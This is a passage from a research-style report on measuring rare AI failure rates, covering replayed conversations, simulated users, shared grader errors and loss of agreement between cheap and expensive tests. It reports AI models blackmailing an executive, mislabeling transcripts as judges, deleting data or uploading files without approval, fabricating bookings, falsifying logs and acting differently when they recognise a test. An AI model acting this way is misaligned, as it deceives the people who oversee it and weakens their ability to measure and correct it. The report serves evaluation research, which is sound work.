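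Most of these forecasts were for the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model to measure. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled each prompt at least 100 times and checked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. 75% of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would have a probability above one half. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate each prompt's probability with less computation, and Angell and colleagues later used it. From estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they closely predicted the chance that at least one of the other 70% would exceed a given level of risk.

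The forecasts can also help divide a red-teaming budget between a cheap model and an expensive one. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write attacks, and assumed that a Sonnet attack cost 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku attack. From a small sample of each model's attacks, they predicted which model would find the single most effective attack for a fixed budget. Their forecasts were right in 63% of 223 comparisons, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' best attacks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In one case, the forecasts correctly favoured generating ten times as many attacks with Haiku, even though Sonnet's best attack improved faster with each additional attempt.

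### Other prompts, judges and environments

The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment, and small changes in wording can greatly change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate for another. Suppose the email agent's failure rate of 0.0001 comes entirely from one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 1,000 requests and causes a leak 10% of the time. A random set of 300 requests would miss that kind of request 74% of the time, and no amount of sampling from a copy on those 300 would then reveal the failure.

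Judge errors can distort the estimate more here than in direct sampling. In the ideal example, the copy fails half the time. Harmless outputs are then about half as likely from the copy as from the original, so each has a weight of about 2, while a failure has a weight of 0.0002. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output among the 500 samples, it adds 2/500 = 0.004 to the estimate, which is 40 times the true rate. An expert should therefore check the flagged outputs with the largest weights first. This check doesn't catch failures that the judge misses, so the estimate still needs the corrections for a cheap grader.

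Even a judge that runs the code can measure the wrong thing. In one of the ALE tests, a function counted as insecure if it failed to reject a malicious file properly. For the two rarest rates on that task, all 13 failures in the direct counts came from code that loaded the file safely but didn't handle the resulting error. The estimates therefore measured the rate of a bug that didn't demonstrate any security risk.

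The weights don't correct for an unrealistic environment either, and using a copy makes realistic testing harder. No evaluator should connect an agent that leaks in half of its runs to a working mailbox, so the copy has to run in a simulation or a sealed sandbox.

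## How closely simulated tests have matched deployment

OpenAI has checked its simulated tests for several ChatGPT models by measuring the same failures in real use after release. The simulations usually predicted whether a failure would become much more or less common, but were less reliable at predicting how often it would happen.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Williams and colleagues give the new model the opening of an old conversation, which they call the prefix, and have it write the next reply. Their forecast of the failure rate is the share of these replies that an automatic grader marks as failures. After release, the same grader labels the new model's replies to real users.

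The 1.3 million conversations in the study came from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 types of behaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as inventing web search results. The GPT-5 conversations were used only as prefixes, so there are forecasts for only the other three releases.

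Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowing the outcome. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts and scoring rules in March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

### Predicting the direction of change

The 92% and 54% accuracy figures for predicting direction come from only 13 cases, which are the changes of at least 1.5-fold in nine kinds of harmful content. OpenAI also had a test set of prompts that had previously made models misbehave, but only for those nine kinds. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted the right direction in 12 cases, and the test set did in seven.

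The test set gave no direction in three of the six cases it got wrong, because neither model produced any extremist content on it. Without those three cases, replay got nine out of ten right and the test set got seven. Replay got all three extremism cases right, but its forecasts moved by only about half a failure per 100,000 replies, so luck may have helped.

When the rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, replay gave the right direction of change in eight of 14 cases and the test set in nine, both little better than chance. Across all 20 types of behaviour, replay gave the right direction for 84% of the larger changes.

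### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecast rates differed from actual rates by a median factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91.

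The correlation between forecast and outcome is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it looks, because some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the published rates give a log-scale correlation of 0.88, while assuming that the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2 gives 0.87.

The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in failures per 100,000 replies.

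| Behaviour | Actual GPT-5.2 rate | GPT-5.4 forecast | Actual GPT-5.4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Five of the 20 forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The forecasts cover only one release, but if an evaluator had used any of those five as a safety limit, the actual failure rate would have been more than twice that limit.

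The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's actual rates would. For a forecast p and K failures in N replies, the score was

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N,

where lower is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, nowhere near significant). An earlier version of the analysis had given it a small lead, also not significant. That version used a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7.

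This score depends mostly on the common behaviours, so it provides little information about the rarest failures. The penalty for underestimating a rate of 300 per 100,000 by a factor of three is a hundred times the penalty for underestimating a rate of 3 per 100,000 by the same factor. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking shifted the average against the simulation, and lying about tools offset about 60% of their combined effect.

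The simulation's forecast had a smaller multiplicative error than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, but a forecast far from the old rate is still a good reason to investigate, as it would have been for lying about tools, whose rate roughly tripled.

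The simulation also predicted rates better than the test set did for six of nine kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirming their second hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the test-set forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, well above that limit, 200,000 replays would produce about 20 failures, and the estimated rate would have a relative standard error of 0.22.

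### Why the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low

Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one or because users' conversations have changed since the previous release. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations from after the release:

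forecast/actual rate = (own-conversation replay/actual rate) × (forecast/own-conversation replay).

The first ratio measures the environment error, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same on both sides. The second measures the prefix error, because only the source of the conversations differs. The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel.

With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for at least an eightfold error in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. If they are right, future forecasts should be more accurate, but the published accuracy figures don't include the fix.

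Using recent conversations may reduce the prefix error. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more within one release than between neighbouring releases, although the largest differences were between releases. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions while it was in use.

Replay can also reveal new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the replayed conversations would have found it before release. However, Williams and colleagues discovered this only after the release, and calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result is limited evidence that the search would find other new kinds of failure.

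For GPT-5.4, researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new type of misbehaviour. They conclude that no new type occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. A type at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, and almost certainly at least ten times. The conclusion assumes that the search catches every type that appears at least ten times.

### The forecast and the outcome share a grader

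The same graders, all running on GPT-5 Thinking, labeled the simulated and the real replies. If they make the same mistakes on each set, the forecast will match the measured rate even when both are wrong.

Suppose a behaviour occurs five times per 100,000 replies, and the grader catches every case but also wrongly flags 30 harmless replies per 100,000. The forecast and the measured rate will both be about 35, seven times the true rate. If the true rate then doubles, the measured rate rises only from 35 to 40, an increase of about 14%.

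Stable false positive rates could also raise the correlation across behaviours, because a grader prone to false alarms would give high rates in both simulated tests and deployment. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier safety reports, so errors this large may be unlikely. But an evaluator can't check that from the forecasts and would still need expert labels on a random sample of real replies.

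### Correlation across behaviours and across runs

The correlation of 0.91 can't be used in the variance formula for paired runs, because it compares overall rates for different behaviours. A control variate needs results that agree on individual runs.

Suppose a mock mailbox and a sandbox each record 20 kinds of failure by the email agent, and each kind has the same rate in both. The correlation across kinds is then 1. But if the failures in the two environments happen on unrelated tasks, the correlation across runs is 0, and pairing runs does not reduce the number of sandbox runs needed.

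When both levels have failure rate p, and a share c of the scenarios that fail at the cheap level also fail at the expensive one, the correlation across runs is

ρ = (c − p)/(1 − p),

which is almost equal to c when failures are rare. Halving the number of expensive runs requires a ρ² of 0.5, so about 71% of the cheap failures would have to fail again at the expensive level.

When GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, each prefix has both a simulated reply and a real one, so OpenAI could calculate c. Williams and colleagues published only the total rates, which don't show how often both replies to the same prefix failed.

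### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising one. In the table, the rates for real and replayed conversations each come from roughly 220,000 to 300,000 conversations, while the rate for each group of traditional evaluations comes from only about 360 to 10,000 samples.

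| Sign of a test | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| The reasoning discusses how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Many of its false alarms on real conversations came from users informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

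These replays used GPT-5.2's own conversations. In an actual forecast, a new model has to continue a conversation that an older model began, which might give it more reason to suspect a test.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Coding agents are harder to replay, because one task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files. Running these commands on live systems could do damage, so Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the result of each command. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the coding agent Codex.

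The simulator was much more realistic when it had more information. Williams and colleagues gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a GPT-5.4 classifier the real and simulated endings of the same task and asked which was real. The classifier chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time with the basic simulator and 49.5% of the time with all the additions. Random guessing would give 50%.

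A convincing simulation can still give the wrong failure rate. If one simulated task in a thousand is unrealistic, the classifier's score will hardly change, but that task may be the one where the agent would have done harm. The original transcript also helps less when the new agent does something the old one never tried. More direct evidence comes from replayed Codex tasks, where GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates were close to its rates in real tasks, roughly within the margins of error.

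Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also used replayed ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often the model would produce harmful content. It warned that these estimates are imperfect because real use changes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later test that compared two models on the same 54,218 replayed Codex tasks. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. This included actions such as deleting cloud data without approval and uploading sensitive files to unapproved services. If we assume the two counts are independent, the 95% interval for Astra's rate runs from about 31% to 70% of Sol's. This is good evidence that the rates differed in the simulation, but OpenAI gives no matching rates from use after release.

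The simulation was also less convincing this time. A classifier running on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original tasks. Several models had performed the original tasks, so the simulation may not be the only reason for the higher rates. In tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

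### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 conversations per model, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat replay correctly predicted which would have the lower rate.

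*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Ranking the models separately for each behaviour gave an average rank correlation of 0.57. This is better evidence than a correlation across behaviours that replay detects differences between models, because a behaviour that is common in every model can't raise it.

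Estimates from WildChat were much less accurate for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. By one measure, the errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the others. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they would probably be of little help in evaluating the email agent.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 judged their WildChat replies to be misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating safety tests, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. But Petri targets serious failures such as deception and resisting oversight, whereas WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect common faults, such as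 making things up. If so, the agreement provides little evidence about rare, serious failures.

### Simulated users and human users

Replaying a single reply needs no simulated user, but tests of longer tasks often use a language model to play the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared such simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent running on GPT-4o handled online shopping requests, such as returning an order, from the τ-Bench benchmark. Across the benchmark's 115 shopping tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the model playing the user changed.

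The human comparison used 18 tasks, selected by the agent's success rate over five runs with simulated users. There were three tasks at each rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, so the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. Its average with people in the United States was 45.2%, but some difficulty levels had large errors, in both directions. Tasks that always failed with simulated users succeeded 31% of the time with people, while those that succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users succeeded only 39% of the time with people. The average gap across difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points.

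Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers selected them. A model with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably not impossible. This explanation works less well for the 60% tasks, which are near the middle of the range.

The kinds of failure also differed. The agent took unnecessary actions in 5.6% of tasks with simulated users and in 7.6% to 13.3% of tasks with people, depending on the group. Sending an unrequested file would be an unnecessary action, so simulated users might make the email agent look too safe. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 24% of those with people, who more often caused the failure themselves.

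The size of the error also varied by user group. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often. A correction estimated from one group may therefore be wrong for another.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 τ-Bench tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start than people did and objected less when something went wrong. Many also rated the agent more favourably. Using the same model as both user and grader could therefore make the agent look better through both easier conversations and higher ratings.

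### Changing the prompts or the grader

OpenAI's comparisons kept the graders fixed, so they don't show how much a measured rate depends on the choice of grader. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, using five safety benchmarks and 13 open models. They graded the answers to each benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's grading method, which gave 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt once, so all five methods graded the same answers, and any differences between their results came only from the grading.

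Unsafe-answer rates had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the grading method changed and the prompts stayed fixed, compared with 9.9 points when the prompts changed and the grading stayed fixed. Grading mattered more for eight of the 13 models, a result Khan and Hadfield-Menell call suggestive given the small sample. In the most extreme case, a benchmark's own grader classified 97% of the answers to its prompts as unsafe, while the other four graders classified between about 12% and 45% as unsafe.

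The rankings were more stable than the rates, but mainly for the safest and least safe models. Gemma-2-9B stayed among the three safest in every combination that could be ranked, while one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. A developer comparing two similar models could therefore get the opposite result by choosing a different benchmark.

Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy, where graders disagreed about whether explaining how to obtain private information counts as helping someone obtain it.

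## When cheap and expensive results stop agreeing

Cheap results that predict the expensive ones well for one version of a model may predict them poorly for the next. The evaluator may not notice, because overall agreement depends mainly on the most common type of failure.

### Two ways to leak a file

Suppose the email agent leaks a confidential file in one task in 1,000. In 90% of these leaks it attaches the file, and in the other 10% it pastes the file's text into the message. The cheap test is a program that compares every outgoing attachment with a list of confidential files. It catches every confidential attachment, misses all pasted text and never raises a false alarm.

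The program flags 0.09% of tasks, so by the formula for a yes-or-no judge,

ρ² = 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.9² / (0.0009 × 0.9991) = 0.90.

If the program costs nothing to run, PPI needs about 1,600 expert labels to reach a relative standard error of 0.25, compared with 16,000 when using expert labels alone.

The developer then trains the agent until the program finds nothing. The agent still leaks pasted text once in 10,000 tasks, but the program now gives the same answer for every task, so its covariance with the expert's labels is zero. The correlation is undefined because the program's answer is constant, but the effect is the same as a correlation of zero. The table shows what happens as training approaches this point.

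| Attachment leaks remaining | True failure rate | ρ² | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00100 | 0.90 | 1,600 |
| 50% | 0.00055 | 0.82 | 5,300 |
| 10% | 0.00019 | 0.47 | 44,000 |
| None | 0.00010 | 0 | 160,000 |

The number of labels needed rises tenfold because failures are rarer and another tenfold because the program no longer helps, a hundredfold in total. When the program raises no false alarms, ρ² is roughly its sensitivity, which falls as the developer fixes the leaks it can detect.

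This is hard to foresee from the original correlation of 0.95. A random sample of 1,600 transcripts from the untrained agent would contain on average about 1.4 attachment leaks and 0.16 pasted leaks. About 65% of such samples would contain at least one attachment leak and no pasted leaks. In those samples, the program and the expert would agree on every transcript, so the estimated correlation would be 1.

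### Failures that only one environment can produce

If a mock mailbox has a broken search function, the agent may get stuck early and finish without doing any harm because it never opened the file. In the sandbox, it would have found the file and sent it.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant measurements. The Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes each built their own version of 12 office tasks, such as writing a welcome email from files that also contain passwords. Both used the same three agents, scoring criteria and LLM judge, and ran each task ten times per agent. The share of completely safe runs differed between the two versions by 1.5 to 7.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 50 to 60 runs per version.

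The environments differed more in how often they tested safety. The judge marked a safety criterion as "not applicable" if the agent never took the step the criterion was about. For one agent on the Singapore tasks, this happened for 2.1% of criteria in Singapore's environment and 12.8% in Korea's. Counting those cases as safe would make the agent look safer in the Korean environment only because it was tested less often there. Leaving them out is better, but it can still bias the estimate if agents tend to get stuck on the riskiest tasks.

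Simulations also produce failures that real use wouldn't. In a flight-booking task, one agent couldn't open the booking site, concluded that it was in a test environment, made up a reservation and added the flights to a calendar. In another run, the language model playing the user confirmed a booking that didn't exist. Like a judge's false alarms, these failures raise the cheap evaluation's failure rate and make its results correlate less with the expensive evaluation's.

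### Blind spots that judges share

A judge can also miss a failure because it misclassifies behaviour as safe. In one of the Korean tasks, the agent had to summarise software issues without revealing the sensitive data in them, but it read only their titles. The judge called this an "effective protective measure". The human reviewer marked the criterion as untested because the agent had never seen the data it was supposed to protect.

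The same judge can be much better at grading one agent than another. Baek and colleagues had people check a tenth of the transcripts, about a dozen per agent in each environment. In the Korean runs, people agreed with the judge on 98.5% of criteria for one agent and 91.9% for another. The second agent had the highest safety scores of the three, so the judge was least reliable where failures were rarest. One or two unusual transcripts could explain the lower agreement. In the Singapore runs, agreement was at least 98.5% for all three agents.

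Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A majority vote of three judges that each catch 90% of leaks will catch 97% if their errors are independent, but only 90% if they all miss the same leaks. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B share an error. When rating sources of information, they treated sources with impossible statistics almost exactly like sources with valid ones, and reasoning before answering didn't help. The experiment didn't involve safety judgements, but it is a reason to test judges on known failures before assuming that their errors are independent.

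A judge's errors may be deliberate. In simulations that followed up its work on agents that turn against their employers, Anthropic describes a model that mislabeled transcripts to influence later outcomes. A judge that did this only for a few important transcripts would still agree with experts almost all the time.

### Runs the model called real

The best-known figures on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email account, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

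Over 500 runs, the model said it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time, and blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of those runs. It said the situation was real 21.4% of the time, and blackmailed him in 55.1% of those. Across all the runs in which it said either, the blackmail rate is about 19%, roughly a third of the rate in the runs it called real. The test might understate what the model would do in a real situation.

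This is only an association, because the model assigned the labels itself. The same reasoning may have made the situation seem real and blackmail seem justified, without either causing the other. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

### Changing awareness directly

Researchers can check whether test awareness causes a model to behave differently by changing that awareness while keeping the scenario the same. The usual method is steering, which finds a pattern of internal activity that accompanies statements such as "this may be a test", then strengthens or weakens it. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) applies steering to three open models by editing their weights. The table shows how often each model carried out harmful tasks that contained realistic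 details.

| Model | Less awareness | Unchanged | More awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

Increasing awareness of being tested made QwQ and the DeepSeek model more harmful, so a test they recognise would overstate their failure rates. Reducing this awareness doubled Qwen3's failure rate, so a test it recognises would understate that rate. Steering had no significant effect on responses to two other sets of harmful requests.

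A model may do more harm in a test because it assumes that nothing is real. All three unedited models carried out 1.7 to 1.9 times as many harmful tasks when the details were obviously fictional as when they were realistic. A mock mailbox full of "example.com" addresses might therefore overstate the email agent's failure rate. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) adds another explanation, that a model may recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following harmful instructions.

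The QwQ results also show that an association can be misleading. Before any steering, on one of the sets of requests where steering made no significant difference, QwQ carried out 16.4% of requests when its reasoning mentioned a test and 38.8% when it didn't. Abdelnabi and Salem think this gap arose because the requests that didn't prompt such reasoning were less harmful, not because awareness made the model safer.

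One weakness of steering is that it can also change how often a model refuses, if the pattern that represents awareness overlaps with the one that produces refusal. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) fixed the activity of 5,000 neurons linked to stated awareness. Models that had mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of their reasoning then did so in at most 1.4%. QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, but the loss of statements about being tested explained only 4% to 10% of that fall. When the researchers repeated the intervention while protecting the refusal pattern, about half of the lost refusals came back.

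So about half of the apparent effect of awareness came from disturbing refusal directly. The two studies also found opposite effects in the same model, QwQ. Feng and colleagues' intervention made it refuse less, whereas Abdelnabi and Salem's made it carry out fewer harmful tasks. The studies used different requests and methods, but their conflicting results show that one steering experiment can't establish even the direction of the bias.

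### Evidence from recent Claude models

Steering experiments on Claude models have mostly suggested that tests understate misbehaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features related to fake or suspicious content. This made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more.

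Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, suppressing awareness made the model cooperate more with human misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes the main result the same way. These experiments may have the same overlap problem as those on open models. If the results hold, they suggest the bias depends on the type of failure, so a correction measured on misuse might not apply to accidental leaks.

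Evaluations can also overestimate failure rates. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen compared behaved worse in evaluations than in production. An evaluator has to measure the bias for each model and type of failure.

Newer models also mention being tested more often. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the rate of such statements as "significantly higher than in prior models".

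### Why deleting the suspicious runs doesn't work

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding every run that mentions a test may not remove every run in which the model recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) checked this on six open models. Internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones reasonably well, but it barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model, and for most of them it was no better than for a random direction in the model's internal activity.

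In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two models to write code in a different style when a prompt looked like a test. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The model still used the test style 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than in deployment-like prompts. In a smaller experiment on the other model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. The researchers deliberately trained the models to behave this way, so the gaps don't show how large the effect is in ordinary models.

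Making tasks more believable may help more than deleting runs. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Even a perfect copy of a company's mail server may therefore not prevent this awareness if the agent's first task is to handle an email about the director's affair.

### New users, new models and training on the test

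Agreement can also fall when neither test has changed. If more staff read their email on phones and ask the agent to paste documents into messages, the rate of pasted leaks might triple, from 0.0001 to 0.0003. The true failure rate of the untrained agent would rise from 0.0010 to 0.0012, while the attachment checker would still report 0.0009. The squared correlation would drop from 0.90 to 0.75.

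Training can change how a model responds to tests that weren't part of that training. OpenAI studied an early phase of o3's training that aimed only to improve capabilities. During this phase, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI had found earlier that such reasoning affected o3's rate of misbehaviour. A comparison between cheap and expensive tests made at the start of this phase could therefore have been out of date by the end.

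Using a cheap test as a training target is more dangerous, because the developer then removes exactly the failures the test detects. Training may also turn some of those failures into ones the test misses. If the email agent learns to paste text instead of attaching files, and half of the former attachment leaks become pasted ones, the true rate falls only to 0.00055 while the program reports zero.

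OpenAI describes a test in which a model under pressure can falsify a log, and it is hard to tell whether training fixed the problem. Between a late checkpoint of capabilities training and the released o3, the misbehaviour rate fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share of runs with reasoning about graders or monitoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to stop writing such reasoning down. OpenAI is still working on ways to distinguish the two. In another test, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8% over the same period, so success on one test may be weak evidence of success on others.

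Alignment training may even help a model recognise tests. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, some of the alignment training in the study of o3 at least doubled the model's evaluation awareness.

### Which estimates become biased

What a loss of correlation does to an estimate depends on where the correction comes from.

| Method | Effect of lost agreement |
|---|---|
| Control variates or PPI, with new random expensive runs | No bias, but precision falls to that of simple counting, or lower if the evaluator keeps an old weight |
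| Two-phase sampling, or importance sampling over scenarios, with new expensive results | No bias if every case has some chance of selection, but an unexpected failure can have a very large weight |
| Rogan–Gladen with old error rates | Biased |
| Cheap results alone, or a statistical model's predictions for untested scenarios | Biased, and more cheap runs don't help |
| Extrapolation from a more failure-prone copy | Biased if the trend changes before it reaches the original model |

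After training, the email agent leaks only pasted text, and the attachment checker finds nothing. With 1,600 new expert labels on random transcripts, PPI gives zero 85% of the time and at least 0.0006 otherwise. Its estimates are very imprecise, but they average out to the true rate of 0.0001. Rogan–Gladen with the old sensitivity of 90% always gives 0/0.9, or zero.

Keeping the old weight can also increase the variance of the estimate. Before training, the best weight for the program was almost exactly 1. Suppose an update to the file list makes the program flag tasks at random, as often as it used to flag leaks, while the agent's failure rate stays at 0.001. PPI with the old weight would then have 1.9 times the variance of an estimate from the expert's labels alone. A new weight would be close to zero and avoid most of this increase.

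Reusing old expert labels is risky even when the result happens to be right. Before training, the expert found 0.0001 more leaks per task than the program did. Adding this difference to the program's new rate of zero gives the correct answer, but only because training did not remove the pasted leaks. If it had removed those too, the same calculation would give a rate of 0.0001 for an agent that never leaks.

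An evaluator who has only cheap results can still get a valid interval by allowing for the largest possible disagreement. Lu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Bias*, use this approach to choose the best of several options with a cheap and an expensive test. Their interval is

cheap average ± (sampling error + B),

where B is a known limit on the difference between the cheap and expensive averages. More runs shrink the sampling error, but they shrink B only if the cheap test itself improves with use. Lu and colleagues keep running the cheap test while a few more runs would reduce B by enough to be worthwhile, and then switch to the expensive one. To support a claim that the email agent leaks less than once in 10,000 tasks, B would have to be below 0.0001. Establishing such a small limit would take about as many expensive runs as measuring the failure rate directly.

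None of these methods can correct an expensive test that is unrealistic. Suppose the email agent leaks once in 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 60% of sandbox tasks as tests and never leaks in those. The sandbox rate is then 0.0004. If the mock mailbox contains the same clues, the agent may fail on the same tasks in both, and the two levels will agree closely. More runs will narrow the interval around 0.0004, which is less than half the true rate.

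### Checking whether the levels still agree

No single check covers all of these causes. An unbiased estimate requires random pairs, but they are bad at finding rare disagreements. A 95% chance of seeing at least one pasted leak requires about 30,000 random transcripts.

1. Draw new random paired runs for every release, and calculate the correction and the weight from those runs only.
2. List the known types of failure and give the cheap test several examples of each, from past incidents, red-teaming or transcripts written for the purpose. If the attachment checker misses all of ten pasted leaks, its sensitivity to that type is below 26% at 95% confidence. This doesn't show how common pasted leaks are, but it shows that the program can't measure them.
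3. Have experts read some of the transcripts that the cheap test passed. A clean random sample of 3,000 shows only that the test misses fewer than about one failure per 1,000 tasks, so use another cheap signal to pick additional ones. For example, a program that looks for long passages shared by an outgoing message and a confidential file would find pasted leaks. Record each transcript's chance of selection, so that the results can also contribute to the estimate.
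4. Report agreement separately for each type of failure, model and user group. Count runs that never reached the risky step separately from safe ones.
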